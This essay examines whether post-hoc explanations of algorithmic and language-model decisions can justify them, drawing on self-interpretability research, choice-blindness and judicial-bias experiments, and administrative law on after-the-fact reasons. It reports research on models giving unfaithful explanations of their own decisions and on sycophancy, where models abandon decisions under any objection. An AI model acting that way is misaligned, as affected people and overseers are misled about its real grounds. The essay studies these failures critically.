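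The training rewards descriptions for being useful and does not directly reward them for being true. Even a true description would not show why the model made its decision, because information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how easily researchers can miss this. In one model, a pattern of internal activity predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and altering the activity along that pattern shifted the explanation. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that shift, so most of the effect had nothing to do with the expert. If a translation of the city's model mentioned the tenant's neighbourhood, the city would have good reason to investigate but would not yet know whether she was denied the grant because of it.

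### Models that report their own weights

Planted-cue tests measure whether models volunteer what influenced them. Models may do better when someone asks about a specific influence. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, extra training in making choices for a hundred imaginary shoppers. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The researchers described each option by five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The shopper always preferred the option with the higher total

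ω₁*a*₁ + ω₂*a*₂ + … + ω₅*a*₅

where each ω is a weight and each *a* is the option's value on that attribute. The models saw fifty of each shopper's choices but never the weights.

The researchers then used new choices to work out which weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state them. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Answers from the same models without the extra training had almost no correlation with the weights. Further training in reporting weights correctly for half of the shoppers raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. For preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for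 people is about 0.80.

This is evidence that a model's account of itself can track what it does. A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual ones, and 0.75 means about 56 per cent. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting, and suggest that the training on choices might also have created a tendency to describe those choices correctly. How the report comes to be accurate may not matter for the guidance condition, but it matters more for predicting whether the report will still be accurate about an unfamiliar kind of decision. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses this question by training models to describe their internal mechanisms, on the hypothesis that a model has access to itself that other explainers lack.

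*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness, but measured whether models disclosed a cue, which is a different skill. The counterfactual study also found that prompting that guided the models with a rationale made the edits smaller and more like those a person would make, but less faithful. A city that adjusted its prompts until the letters sounded right to its caseworkers could easily make the letters less faithful too.

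The tenant could benefit from this research if the city used it to check her letter. The city can estimate how much weight the model gives each fact by running many altered files, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their shoppers, and compare the results with the weights the model reports. But someone has to choose which facts to ask about, and nobody would ask about the neighbourhood without suspecting that it mattered. Separate weights for arrears and a recent move are also a poor way to express a policy of refusing only people who have both.

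### A judgment with a chatbot in it

Officials can also use a language model to write reasons for their own decisions. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an autistic child's family should pay fees for his therapy. Padilla asked ChatGPT whether the law exempted autistic children from such fees, and included its affirmative answer in a judgment for the family. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because Padilla had consulted the chatbot after reaching his decision and grounding it in law.

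The judgment therefore stood because ChatGPT was used after the decision had been made, though the same timing makes a model's reasons for its own decisions suspect. ChatGPT had not decided anything, so it did not matter whether its text reflected its own workings. The question was whether Padilla had grounds for the ruling and would stand by them. The same applies to a caseworker who decides on a refusal and then has a language model tidy up her letter, provided she checks that the letter still gives her reasons.

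In a busy housing office, a model might recommend a refusal and draft the letter, which a caseworker then reads and signs. Because the draft is fluent and mentions the right policy, she has less cause to look for her own reason than if the model had returned only a score. Her signature alone does not show that she has adopted the model's reason.

### Changing the answer when challenged

Unlike a SHAP chart, a language model can reply to an objection. If the tenant writes that she paid her arrears in March, the model can apologise, withdraw the reason and approve the grant. This may not show that the model meets the answerability condition, because it might have given way to any objection. Young cites research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift towards answers that users suggest. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it consistently in five leading assistants, and Ethan Perez and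 colleagues found more of it in larger models.

A reversal is a response to reasons only if a worse objection would have failed. The city could test this by sending the model two sets of complaints that are equally polite and confident. In one set, each tenant encloses a receipt that disproves the stated reason. In the other, tenants merely insist that the decision is wrong. A simple measure would be

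responsiveness = share of refusals reversed after sound objections − share reversed after unsound ones

A model that reversed 90 per cent of refusals in the first set and 85 per cent in the second would score 0.05. It would mostly be complying, and would favour tenants who were willing to argue. If it reversed 90 per cent in the first set but only 5 per cent in the second, it would score 0.85 and behave much as Pettit asks a conversable agent to, whatever its internal process. Someone who thinks good reasons suffice could reasonably accept that second model even if its first letters were often unfaithful. Defenders of the guidance condition would reply that only tenants who write back benefit.

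A model's admission of error is weaker evidence than a reversal of its decision. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify which answer a teenager had written, then explained their judgments after learning the truth. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. Many sounded thoughtful about stereotyping, but the model that described the bias most fluently also showed it most strongly. The study did not test whether a model that had just described its bias would judge the next case better.

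A model that does better for the rest of one conversation may still treat the next tenant the same way. Her application normally goes to the model in a new conversation, which contains nothing about the earlier complaint unless the office puts it there. If one tenant shows that a month's arrears should not have counted against him, the office has to record the correction, change the model's instructions, and rerun the files of people it refused for the same reason. The model cannot commit the office to taking these steps.

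## Are human officials held to a lower standard?

A caseworker's letter explaining a decision may be no more reliable than a model's explanation. She might refuse a tenant because of an impression she cannot put into words, and then sincerely write that she did so because of rent arrears. If tenants accept such letters from her, it can seem unfair to demand more of a program.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal-opacity argument and finds a version of it in the work of the philosopher Cameron Buckner. Psychologists have shown that people are often wrong about what caused their decisions and make up a reason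 afterwards. We still let doctors and judges justify their decisions by giving reasons, without asking what happened in their brains. According to the argument, a model's post-hoc explanation should therefore be enough too.

Peters quotes a later paper in which Zerilli adds that explanations of a model should predict what it will do at least as well as people's own explanations predict what they will do. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two.

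Bonezzi (2022) describes three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The science writer Emma Young (2022) reports that Bonezzi's team thinks this happens because people mistakenly believe they understand how others decide, which is much what Zerilli and colleagues suspected.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Psychology can support only the claim about how transparent people are. Someone could accept that claim and conclude that tenants are owed more transparency whether a caseworker or a model makes the decision.

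### Defending a choice nobody made

Buckner relies partly on research into choice blindness. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Even counting swaps they reported afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 per cent.

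The participants explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde might say they liked the woman's dark hair. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, that made-up reasons are the norm and we should suspect ordinary explanations too. But some participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so they still had some access to what they had preferred.

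Other studies have found similar results. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, a study of 60 people, participants detected about 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent between sad ones. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports that shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea detected no more than a third of swaps. They detected no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

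In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people, measured their pupils, and later asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Pupils widened at the swaps even when participants said nothing. Of the 206 swaps that nobody had reported at the time, participants later identified 135 (65.5 per cent).

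The correction is large for colour photographs, where participants later identified 115 of 138 unreported swaps. They identified only 20 of 68 for faces like those in the original study, though people remember unfamiliar faces poorly and may have forgotten swaps they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues also caution that people may behave differently when a live experimenter performs a card trick.

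Their result weakens the claim that people do not know their own minds, but does little to make stated reasons more trustworthy. Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the photograph experiment. Eight later said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, and nine said they had thought the false outcomes were part of the experiment. They knew what they had chosen and defended something else because the situation seemed to require it. A caseworker who has to fill in a box marked "reason for refusal" might do the same.

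### Judges and the sympathetic defendant

Judges make more consequential decisions than someone choosing between two faces. They also have legal training, hear arguments from both sides, and know that they must explain themselves. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. They randomly varied which precedent each judge received and whether the defendant bringing the appeal was a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist. The differences between the defendants had no legal bearing on guilt.

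The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

Later work makes the size of this effect doubtful. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries and found a nine-point gap between the defendants, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.06). The larger study includes the American data, so it is not an independent replication. If the gap among its 29 American judges was still about 45 points, the gap among the other judges was only about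 five. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) then tested 61 federal judges on a car-accident case in a preregistered experiment and found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome.

The evidence for other irrelevant influences looks stronger. In the seven-country study, the instructions for setting a prison term included an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher number tended to impose longer sentences. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, review many experiments and field studies in which factors outside the law influenced judges. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, also found such influences among serving Chinese judges, and showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise the biased result.

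Officials can also leave out respectable grounds for their decisions. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal part in their thinking. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) found that a precedent influenced the judges' decisions anyway, although their opinions did not cite it.

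These experiments give the equal-opacity argument limited support. Skilled people who write careful reasons can leave out something that changed the result, just as a language model can when researchers plant a cue. The experiments do not show how often this happens in court, or that people omit such factors as often as any particular explanation program does.

### Living up to a reason

Peters accepts that people make up reasons but thinks the comparison ignores what they do next. In his example, a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. If she soon makes decisions that conflict with this, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent rather than conclude that inexperience is only sometimes a reason for her. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism by acting in line with the reasons they give, so a reason that was false when the recruiter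 gave it can become true of her later decisions. Philosophers call this mindshaping.

Schauer argues that people who give a reason owe it to others to stand by it. Peters adds the psychological claim that they usually do. Explanation programs have no comparable effect on the models they describe. A program might attribute a prediction of reoffending to a man's age when the model had used his ethnicity, and the model would go on using ethnicity until a programmer changed it. Peters fears that people will trust the explanation anyway, because they are used to people who try to act on the reasons they give.

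His evidence comes partly from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008), which he cites, reports that people who saw the same pairs again kept choosing the face they had defended. He also cites a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues in which people received false feedback about their answers to a political question. Many accepted it, and the change in attitude could last at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the view they had not originally held.

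However, Peters's argument requires people to stick to the reason they gave, and these people were only shown to stick to a choice. On his account, someone who defends the wrong face by praising its dark hair should start to favour dark-haired faces in other pairs, but the follow-ups he describes did not test that. Grassi and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the lasting shifts, suggesting that people changed their minds when they saw the swapped option and later forgot what they had first preferred.

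Peters argues indirectly that people usually live up to their stated reasons. If they often failed to, others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, and this seldom happens. The lack of accusations may be good evidence about friends or close colleagues, who see much of what each other do, but it is poor evidence about a housing office, where each tenant sees one letter. A caseworker could spend years citing arrears against some tenants and ignoring them in other tenants' files without anyone noticing.

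### A single decision

Even if the caseworker reliably follows the stated reason in later decisions, that comes too late for the tenant who was already refused. Later applicants can better predict the caseworker's decisions, but the refused tenant benefits only if the caseworker reopens her file and checks whether the stated reason would have led to a refusal.

Acting consistently on a reason does not make it a good one, either. A caseworker who invented a foolish reason and then followed it would repeat the mistake with other tenants. The new commitment also may not replace the old motive. Peters says that it can merge with whatever originally caused the decision, so someone prejudiced against a neighbourhood might become strict about arrears everywhere and still be harsher towards that neighbourhood.

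Reasons are more likely to affect a single decision if the official writes them before deciding. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested this in one of four experiments that together involved 184 Chinese judges. In the case the judges were given, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle had hit someone, who then needed 56 days of hospital treatment. The law required him to pay for the victim's lost income, which he could not easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons before giving a verdict were more inclined to follow the law than those who wrote them afterwards.

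Liu (2018) reports in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* that writing reasons first also made judges significantly less susceptible to a biasing stimulus. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, which suggests that the benefit comes more from thinking longer than from any promise to others. In another experiment in the dissertation, telling judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously made no detectable difference. Peters would expect the prospect of criticism to matter, though criticism may have little effect when nobody knows who made the decision.

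But Liu found that judges' biases grew stronger when they left the writing of reasons to someone else, as they might to a law clerk. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen that now works in roughly this way. The judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. Revising may restore some of the thought lost by delegating the writing. But an official who decides first and has a program write the reasons gives up the practice with the best evidence behind it, so having a human decide does not guarantee the advantage Peters describes.

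### Could an agency bind its model?

Peters thinks that making a model's outputs conform to its explanations would usually defeat the purpose of using the model. If simple reasons determined the outputs, the model would lose the complexity that he assumes, for the sake of argument, makes it accurate, and the office could apply the reasons without it. However, he compares one person with one computer system and sets aside arrangements that combine them. A housing office combines them, and its staff could keep its decisions consistent with the explanations.

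For example, the office could keep a register of every reason it gives for a refusal and check new and past decisions against it. If the office was unwilling to apply a reason to everyone, it would have to withdraw that reason or explain why the other cases differed.

In the earlier example of a hundred applicants, the office could keep its word without changing any decisions if its letters cited both arrears and a recent move. A model with thousands of features would produce many more conflicts. Zhou and Joachims found such conflicts with short reasons even when the system was always correct. To resolve them, staff would have to write longer letters, override the model or replace it with a simpler one. Peters is therefore right that an explanation program cannot bind a model by describing it, but an agency can bind itself if it is willing to take such steps. The office could also use the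 register to check caseworkers' consistency, by comparing their letters with their decisions, instead of taking it on trust.

### Reasons to expect more of a model

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people. They start from the principle that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made, which Zerilli and colleagues also accept. We can often find out how an algorithm's design led to its output, whereas nobody can yet trace a person's beliefs and intentions to the structure of her brain. We also design algorithms and can change them, which makes us more responsible for what they do.

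Their example is the Lion Air crash of 2018, which killed 189 people. A control system in the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on a single sensor, which malfunctioned, and the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would explain its action the way people explain one another's, but it would not help an engineer prevent the next crash. Similarly, "the model refused you because you were in arrears" would not reveal that the city's payment records reach the model a month late.

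Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every model can meet even the human standard. An image classifier may depend on combinations of pixel values that people have no word for, so there may be no honest way to state its grounds as a belief or a reason. This worry is less pressing for a model that uses rent and changes of address, although it too may combine them in ways that cannot be described.

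The experiments on judges show how much more testing a model allows. Each judge could decide the appeal only once without already knowing the case, so the researchers had to compare groups, and they cannot say which judges would have ruled differently for the other defendant. The city can rerun a tenant's file with only her neighbourhood changed. If it can learn this way whether each tenant's neighbourhood mattered, it should check, even though nobody could learn the same about a caseworker.

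Scale strengthens the case for holding models to a higher standard. Suppose twenty caseworkers each decide 500 applications a year, and one of them marks down applicants from a particular neighbourhood while falsely citing arrears. She can affect at most 500 applicants a year, and a tenant who applies again will probably get a different caseworker. A single model with the same fault can affect all 10,000, and will treat a repeat application the same way. Real caseworkers would be less independent than this example assumes, because people often share prejudices. But a model is designed to apply the same formula to every case, so its errors repeat, and a city that saves money by using one can afford to examine it more closely than it examines any one employee. A single correction can also change how the model treats everybody.

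### From minds to institutions

Jocelyn Maclure, another philosopher, thinks people who make the equal-opacity argument are wrong to focus on the transparency of individual minds. As Peters summarises his view, people make decisions within institutions whose norms and checks can make up for the limits of individual minds. Maclure wants the law to require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify the ones that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

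The judges in the experiments had some of this support, including written arguments from both sides and a duty to give reasons, but they had no colleagues to persuade and no appeal court above them. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how far irrelevant facts sway real cases. But an appeal court that read the opinions in Spamann and Klöhn's study would have found only legal and policy arguments. Courts that review one opinion at a time can catch unsound reasons much more easily than omitted ones. Detecting what these opinions left out required random assignment and a comparison across judges.

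Such comparisons don't require knowing what anyone was thinking. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that an explanation we find for ourselves may be as good as one the decision-maker gives us. Widespread habits and social norms can explain a human decision even when the person who made it could not. If a housing office refuses applicants from one neighbourhood more often than its stated criteria predict, an auditor may trace this to an old office habit that no caseworker would think to mention, and could audit a model in the same way.

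The comparison with human officials gives little support for holding machines to a lower standard. We accept officials' reasons provisionally, and we change our view of a decision if we discover that a bribe or prejudice influenced it. We tolerate such hidden influences mostly because we can't detect them. The evidence on judges is a reason for officials to write their own reasons before they decide, and for their employers to check whether decisions follow the recorded reasons. An agency that runs a model can check this more thoroughly than one that relies on caseworkers, so it has less excuse for not doing so.

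Moving the standard to institutions does not make them honest. The Chinese judges' opinions left out precedent because the rules forbade the judges to rely on it openly, so the opinions would have been incomplete even if the judges had fully understood their own reasoning. A city whose refusal letter has room for only one reason puts its caseworkers in a similar position.

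## How does the law treat reasons supplied after the decision?

Courts dealt with reasons supplied after a decision long before explanation programs existed. An authority that has lost confidence in its original reason often tries to defend the decision with a better one. American and English courts generally refuse to consider the better reason, even if it would have justified the decision when it was made.

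### The managers' shares

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Federal Water Service, a utility company, needed the Commission's approval to reorganise. While the Commission was considering the company's plans, its managers bought preferred shares that would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The Commission accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price, but it ruled that managers must not trade in a company's shares during its reorganisation. It made them surrender the shares they had bought for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest.

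The Commission claimed to be applying principles that courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found no such principle. In court, the Commission offered a different defence, arguing that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own long experience showed why a strict rule was necessary. The Court replied that the case would have been very different if the Commission had made a rule on that basis. Since it had not, the Court judged the order only on the grounds the Commission had acted on.

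Congress had asked the Commission, not the courts, to decide what was fair to investors. Judges who upheld the order based on a policy the Commission had never adopted would be making that decision themselves. The Court added that judges cannot review a decision unless they know the reasons for it.

Justice Hugo Black and two colleagues dissented. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million under their own plan, and Black thought the Commission's objection to this was clear enough. He thought the Court was merely asking for more words, and that such demands could slow agencies down with detail. Later events partly supported him. The Commission ruled against the managers again, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, four years after its first ruling, so the managers had gained only a decision that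 the Commission was prepared to defend as its own policy.

### Why agencies differ from trial judges

Babic and colleagues, who think good reasons are enough, took appeal courts as their model. But in *Chenery*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated agencies differently from trial judges. An appeal court must uphold a trial judge's correct result even if she gave the wrong reason for it, because the appeal court could supply the right reason itself and sending the case back would waste time. It cannot do this if the result depends on a fact that only a jury could decide. The Supreme Court treated an agency's policy judgments like a jury's findings.

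The Supreme Court also regularly upholds Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated (Stack 2007). Stack argues that the stricter rule for agencies is based on more than distrust of agency lawyers.

The appeal-court comparison works best where the law leaves the authority nothing to decide. If the city's rules barred anyone above a fixed income from receiving a rent grant, and the tenant's income was above it, a court could uphold the refusal on that ground, whatever reason the letter gave, without making a judgment that belonged to the authority. But the council left it to its housing office to judge whether two months of arrears make a grant pointless. A judge who supplied that reason would be making the office's decision for it, and an explanation program has no more authority to do that than a judge has.

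### Explaining an old decision or making a new one

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Chief Justice Roberts set out how an agency can still improve on its reasons. The case concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had arrived in the United States as children stay and work there for two years at a time without fear of deportation. Everyone agreed that the department could end the programme. In September 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, did so solely because the attorney general had concluded that DACA was unlawful.

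A district court found Duke's explanation for ending DACA inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded in June 2018 with a memorandum that left the decision in place and added reasons for it. She wrote that doubts about DACA's legality would justify ending it even if it was lawful. She also preferred to leave such relief to Congress and wanted to send a message that the government would enforce immigration law.

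Roberts held that the department could either explain more fully the reasons it had at the time, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for any reasons it liked, provided it followed the procedures for a new decision. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so the Court disregarded her additions. Even her point about doubtful legality was new, because an agency may choose to keep a programme whose legality is in doubt but presumably has to do something about an illegal one.

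Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that demanding a new decision was a useless formality, and that the rule should restrict only what lawyers argue in court, not what officials do. Roberts replied that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker". People can respond to a decision properly only if they know the reasons when the agency makes it. Giving the reasons then also gives people more confidence that those reasons are not just convenient for a lawsuit, and means that neither they nor the courts have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

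Duke's original reason then failed too. At most, the attorney general's conclusion showed that DACA recipients could not lawfully receive work permits and benefits. Duke had not considered withdrawing those while continuing to protect people from deportation. The government argued that it made sense to link the two. Roberts allowed that there might be a valid reason to do so, but this did not show that the department had ever considered separating them. Nor had Duke considered the people who had enrolled in degrees, bought homes or started businesses in reliance on the programme. She had to weigh their interests, though she might have decided that other concerns outweighed them.

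English authorities can also make a decision again. Local Government Lawyer's *When a decision maker gives retro reasons* describes a parish that challenged a council's approval of a development. Before the case reached the Court of Appeal, the council decided again, this time acknowledging that the development conflicted with its policy but finding it justified anyway. The parish could not challenge that second decision.

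A fresh decision protects people only if somebody might decide differently. An official who reopens the tenant's file could notice something new, or find that the proposed reason would also exclude people the office wants to help. If the city reran the same model on the same file, it would get the same score, and the second decision would be as pointless as Kavanaugh feared.

### True reasons that come too late

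In the best-known English case, *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), a man who had moved from Greece applied to Westminster council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account and received no reply. According to vLex's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, it then refused him because it was not satisfied that his family had suffered harassment, and thought he could reasonably have stayed in his accommodation. The council later admitted that this reason was inaccurate. An official told the court in a sworn statement that it had really refused him because the family still had accommodation available in Greece.

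The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons. Lord Justice Hutchinson accepted that an official's evidence can clear up an ambiguous phrase, restore a missing word or correct a copying error, and in exceptional cases add to the reasons. But he said the function of such evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not ...".

The official's sworn statement may well have been true, but the court required more than an accurate account of what had guided the decision. The judges held the council to what it had told the applicant, who had to rely on the council's letter in deciding whether to challenge the refusal and what evidence to collect.

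Other English sources give more practical grounds for the rule. Landmark Chambers' *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014) reports a judge's fear that a planning inspector who wrote a statement after the decision would fit answers to the gaps in the original letter. The judge also feared that challengers would then demand to cross-examine the inspector, and that people would become suspicious about the real reasons. Local Government Lawyer describes the rule as part of a bargain in which the authority's version of the facts generally prevails, because courts rarely hear witnesses in these cases, but the authority must stand by its formal record in return.

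In *Shvidler* (July 2025), the UK Supreme Court restated that an authority generally cannot defend a decision by reasons that were "not in its mind when the decision was taken" (quoted in Fordham, 2025, *The View from the Bench*). This applies to ordinary public-law challenges, which examine how the authority reasoned at the time. Together with *Ermakov*, it means that an authority should normally rely on a reason it both had and gave. A caseworker who finds the tenant's arrears only after the refusal cannot meet that standard by citing them, even if they would have been a good reason to refuse.

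The English rule is less strict when an error made no difference. Hutchinson acknowledged that a court can refuse a remedy if the authority would clearly reach the same decision again, but he thought it should very rarely do so on the strength of reasons that emerged during the lawsuit. Under a statutory test, courts now consider whether the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Fordham reads the Court of Appeal in *Bradbury* (2025) as telling judges to examine how the error affected the process the authority actually went through. The decision may therefore discourage them from guessing what a lawful process would have produced.

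German law is stricter in its wording. Section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds that moved it to its decision, which comes very close to requiring its motivating reasons. But section 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure lets an authority supplement its reasons for a discretionary decision while the case is in court. This avoids a second round of proceedings, though the challenger may have to answer an argument she had not seen when she sued. The authority may only supplement its reasoning, so if it never exercised its discretion, it cannot use this provision to do so for the first time in court.

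Under that limit, a German housing office that had weighed the tenant's circumstances could add a consideration in court, but an office that had simply accepted a model's score could not, because it would have no weighing to supplement.

### A reasonable decision with a contrived reason

American courts usually review the reason an agency gave without asking whether it was sincere. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

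The Court found Ross's choice reasonable on the evidence. The Census Bureau preferred to estimate citizenship from existing records, and predicted that the citizenship question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent. But it based this figure on a gap in earlier response rates, and could not rule out other causes for that gap. It also had not yet built the model it needed for its own estimates. Both options were uncertain, and it was Ross's job to choose between them.

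The Court still sent the decision back, because the stated reason did not explain it. Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggested that he was then thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director first approached two other offices, neither of which enforced the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the attorney general. Its formal request drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff, and the department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

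The director was doing on a larger scale what the caseworker does when she searches the tenant's file for something to support a refusal. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court objected because agencies must explain themselves so that courts and the public receive "genuine justifications for important decisions". The Court did not rule that a citizenship question was unlawful, and Ross could in theory have tried again. But five days after the ruling, the Justice Department announced that the census form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

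This ruling is hard to reconcile with the view that good reasons are enough to justify a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the reason Ross gave could support his decision, but rejected the decision because he had not made it for that reason. The Court kept the exception narrow, however. Agencies may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, including political ones, and judges normally inquire into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. In Ross's case, the only stated reason seemed contrived. The judges could see this because the parties had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record.

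### Two meanings of "post hoc"

American judges call a reason post hoc if an agency offers it after it has acted, while computer scientists call an explanation post hoc if it comes after the model's output. The tenant received her refusal and the reason in the same letter, so her explanation is post hoc in the computer scientist's sense but not in the legal one.

The rule in *Chenery* would therefore do little for her if the city stood by its letter. The rule binds federal agencies, so suppose one runs the fund. Once she had disproved the arrears, the rule would stop the agency from citing her recent move instead, but it would not reveal that the arrears had hardly affected her score.

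To show that, she would need an argument like the one that defeated Ross, and she would have trouble making it because nobody at the housing office schemed to hide anything. If the arrears lowered her score slightly and the move lowered it a lot, the agency could describe the arrears as one of several reasons and point out that the law allows unstated ones. But a judge could still rule for her, because the U.S. Supreme Court described the fault in Ross's case as a mismatch between the decision and its explanation, and an inaccurate program can produce a mismatch without anyone lying.

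The evidence, at least, would be much easier to collect in the tenant's case. Ross's opponents had to infer his intentions from emails and testimony, whereas the agency could remove the arrears from the tenant's file and rerun the model in seconds. But the rerun would help her only if the agency had kept the version of the model that scored her and a court made the agency disclose the result.

### Rules for automated decisions

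Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Under the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender does not have to justify using those factors. It may write "length of residence", for example, without explaining why length of residence should matter.

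The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can put different factors first, just as different baselines can for Shapley values. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both comply with the rule.

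The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued circulars applying this rule to complex models. It warned lenders that a model's opacity does not excuse inaccurate reasons, and that lenders who use post-hoc methods must be able to check how well those methods approximate the model. The Bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but the regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons.

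European law requires information about an automated decision to be both true and usable. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the EU Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that her right under EU data protection law to meaningful information about the logic involved entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the computation would not be enough, since neither would be intelligible to her.

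The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true of the model and still leave out a great deal. A tenant who learned only that she would have qualified without her arrears would know one thing the model did with her data but not the procedure it applied. The court's suggestion is therefore in tension with its own standard, although judges can still ask for more because the court said only that such an explanation "might" be enough.

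France's Constitutional Council went further in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, which concerned administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. It held that the responsible authority must master the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An authority therefore may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

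This rule requires true grounds and, unlike the other rules, bars an authority from letting an algorithm decide alone if the authority cannot explain it. The prohibition is aimed at systems that keep changing while in use. A model that learned from old records and then stayed fixed, as the city's presumably did, does not revise its own rules in that way. But the duty to explain still applies to it, and an office that relied on LIME or SHAP would struggle to claim that it had mastered a model whose workings it could only approximate.

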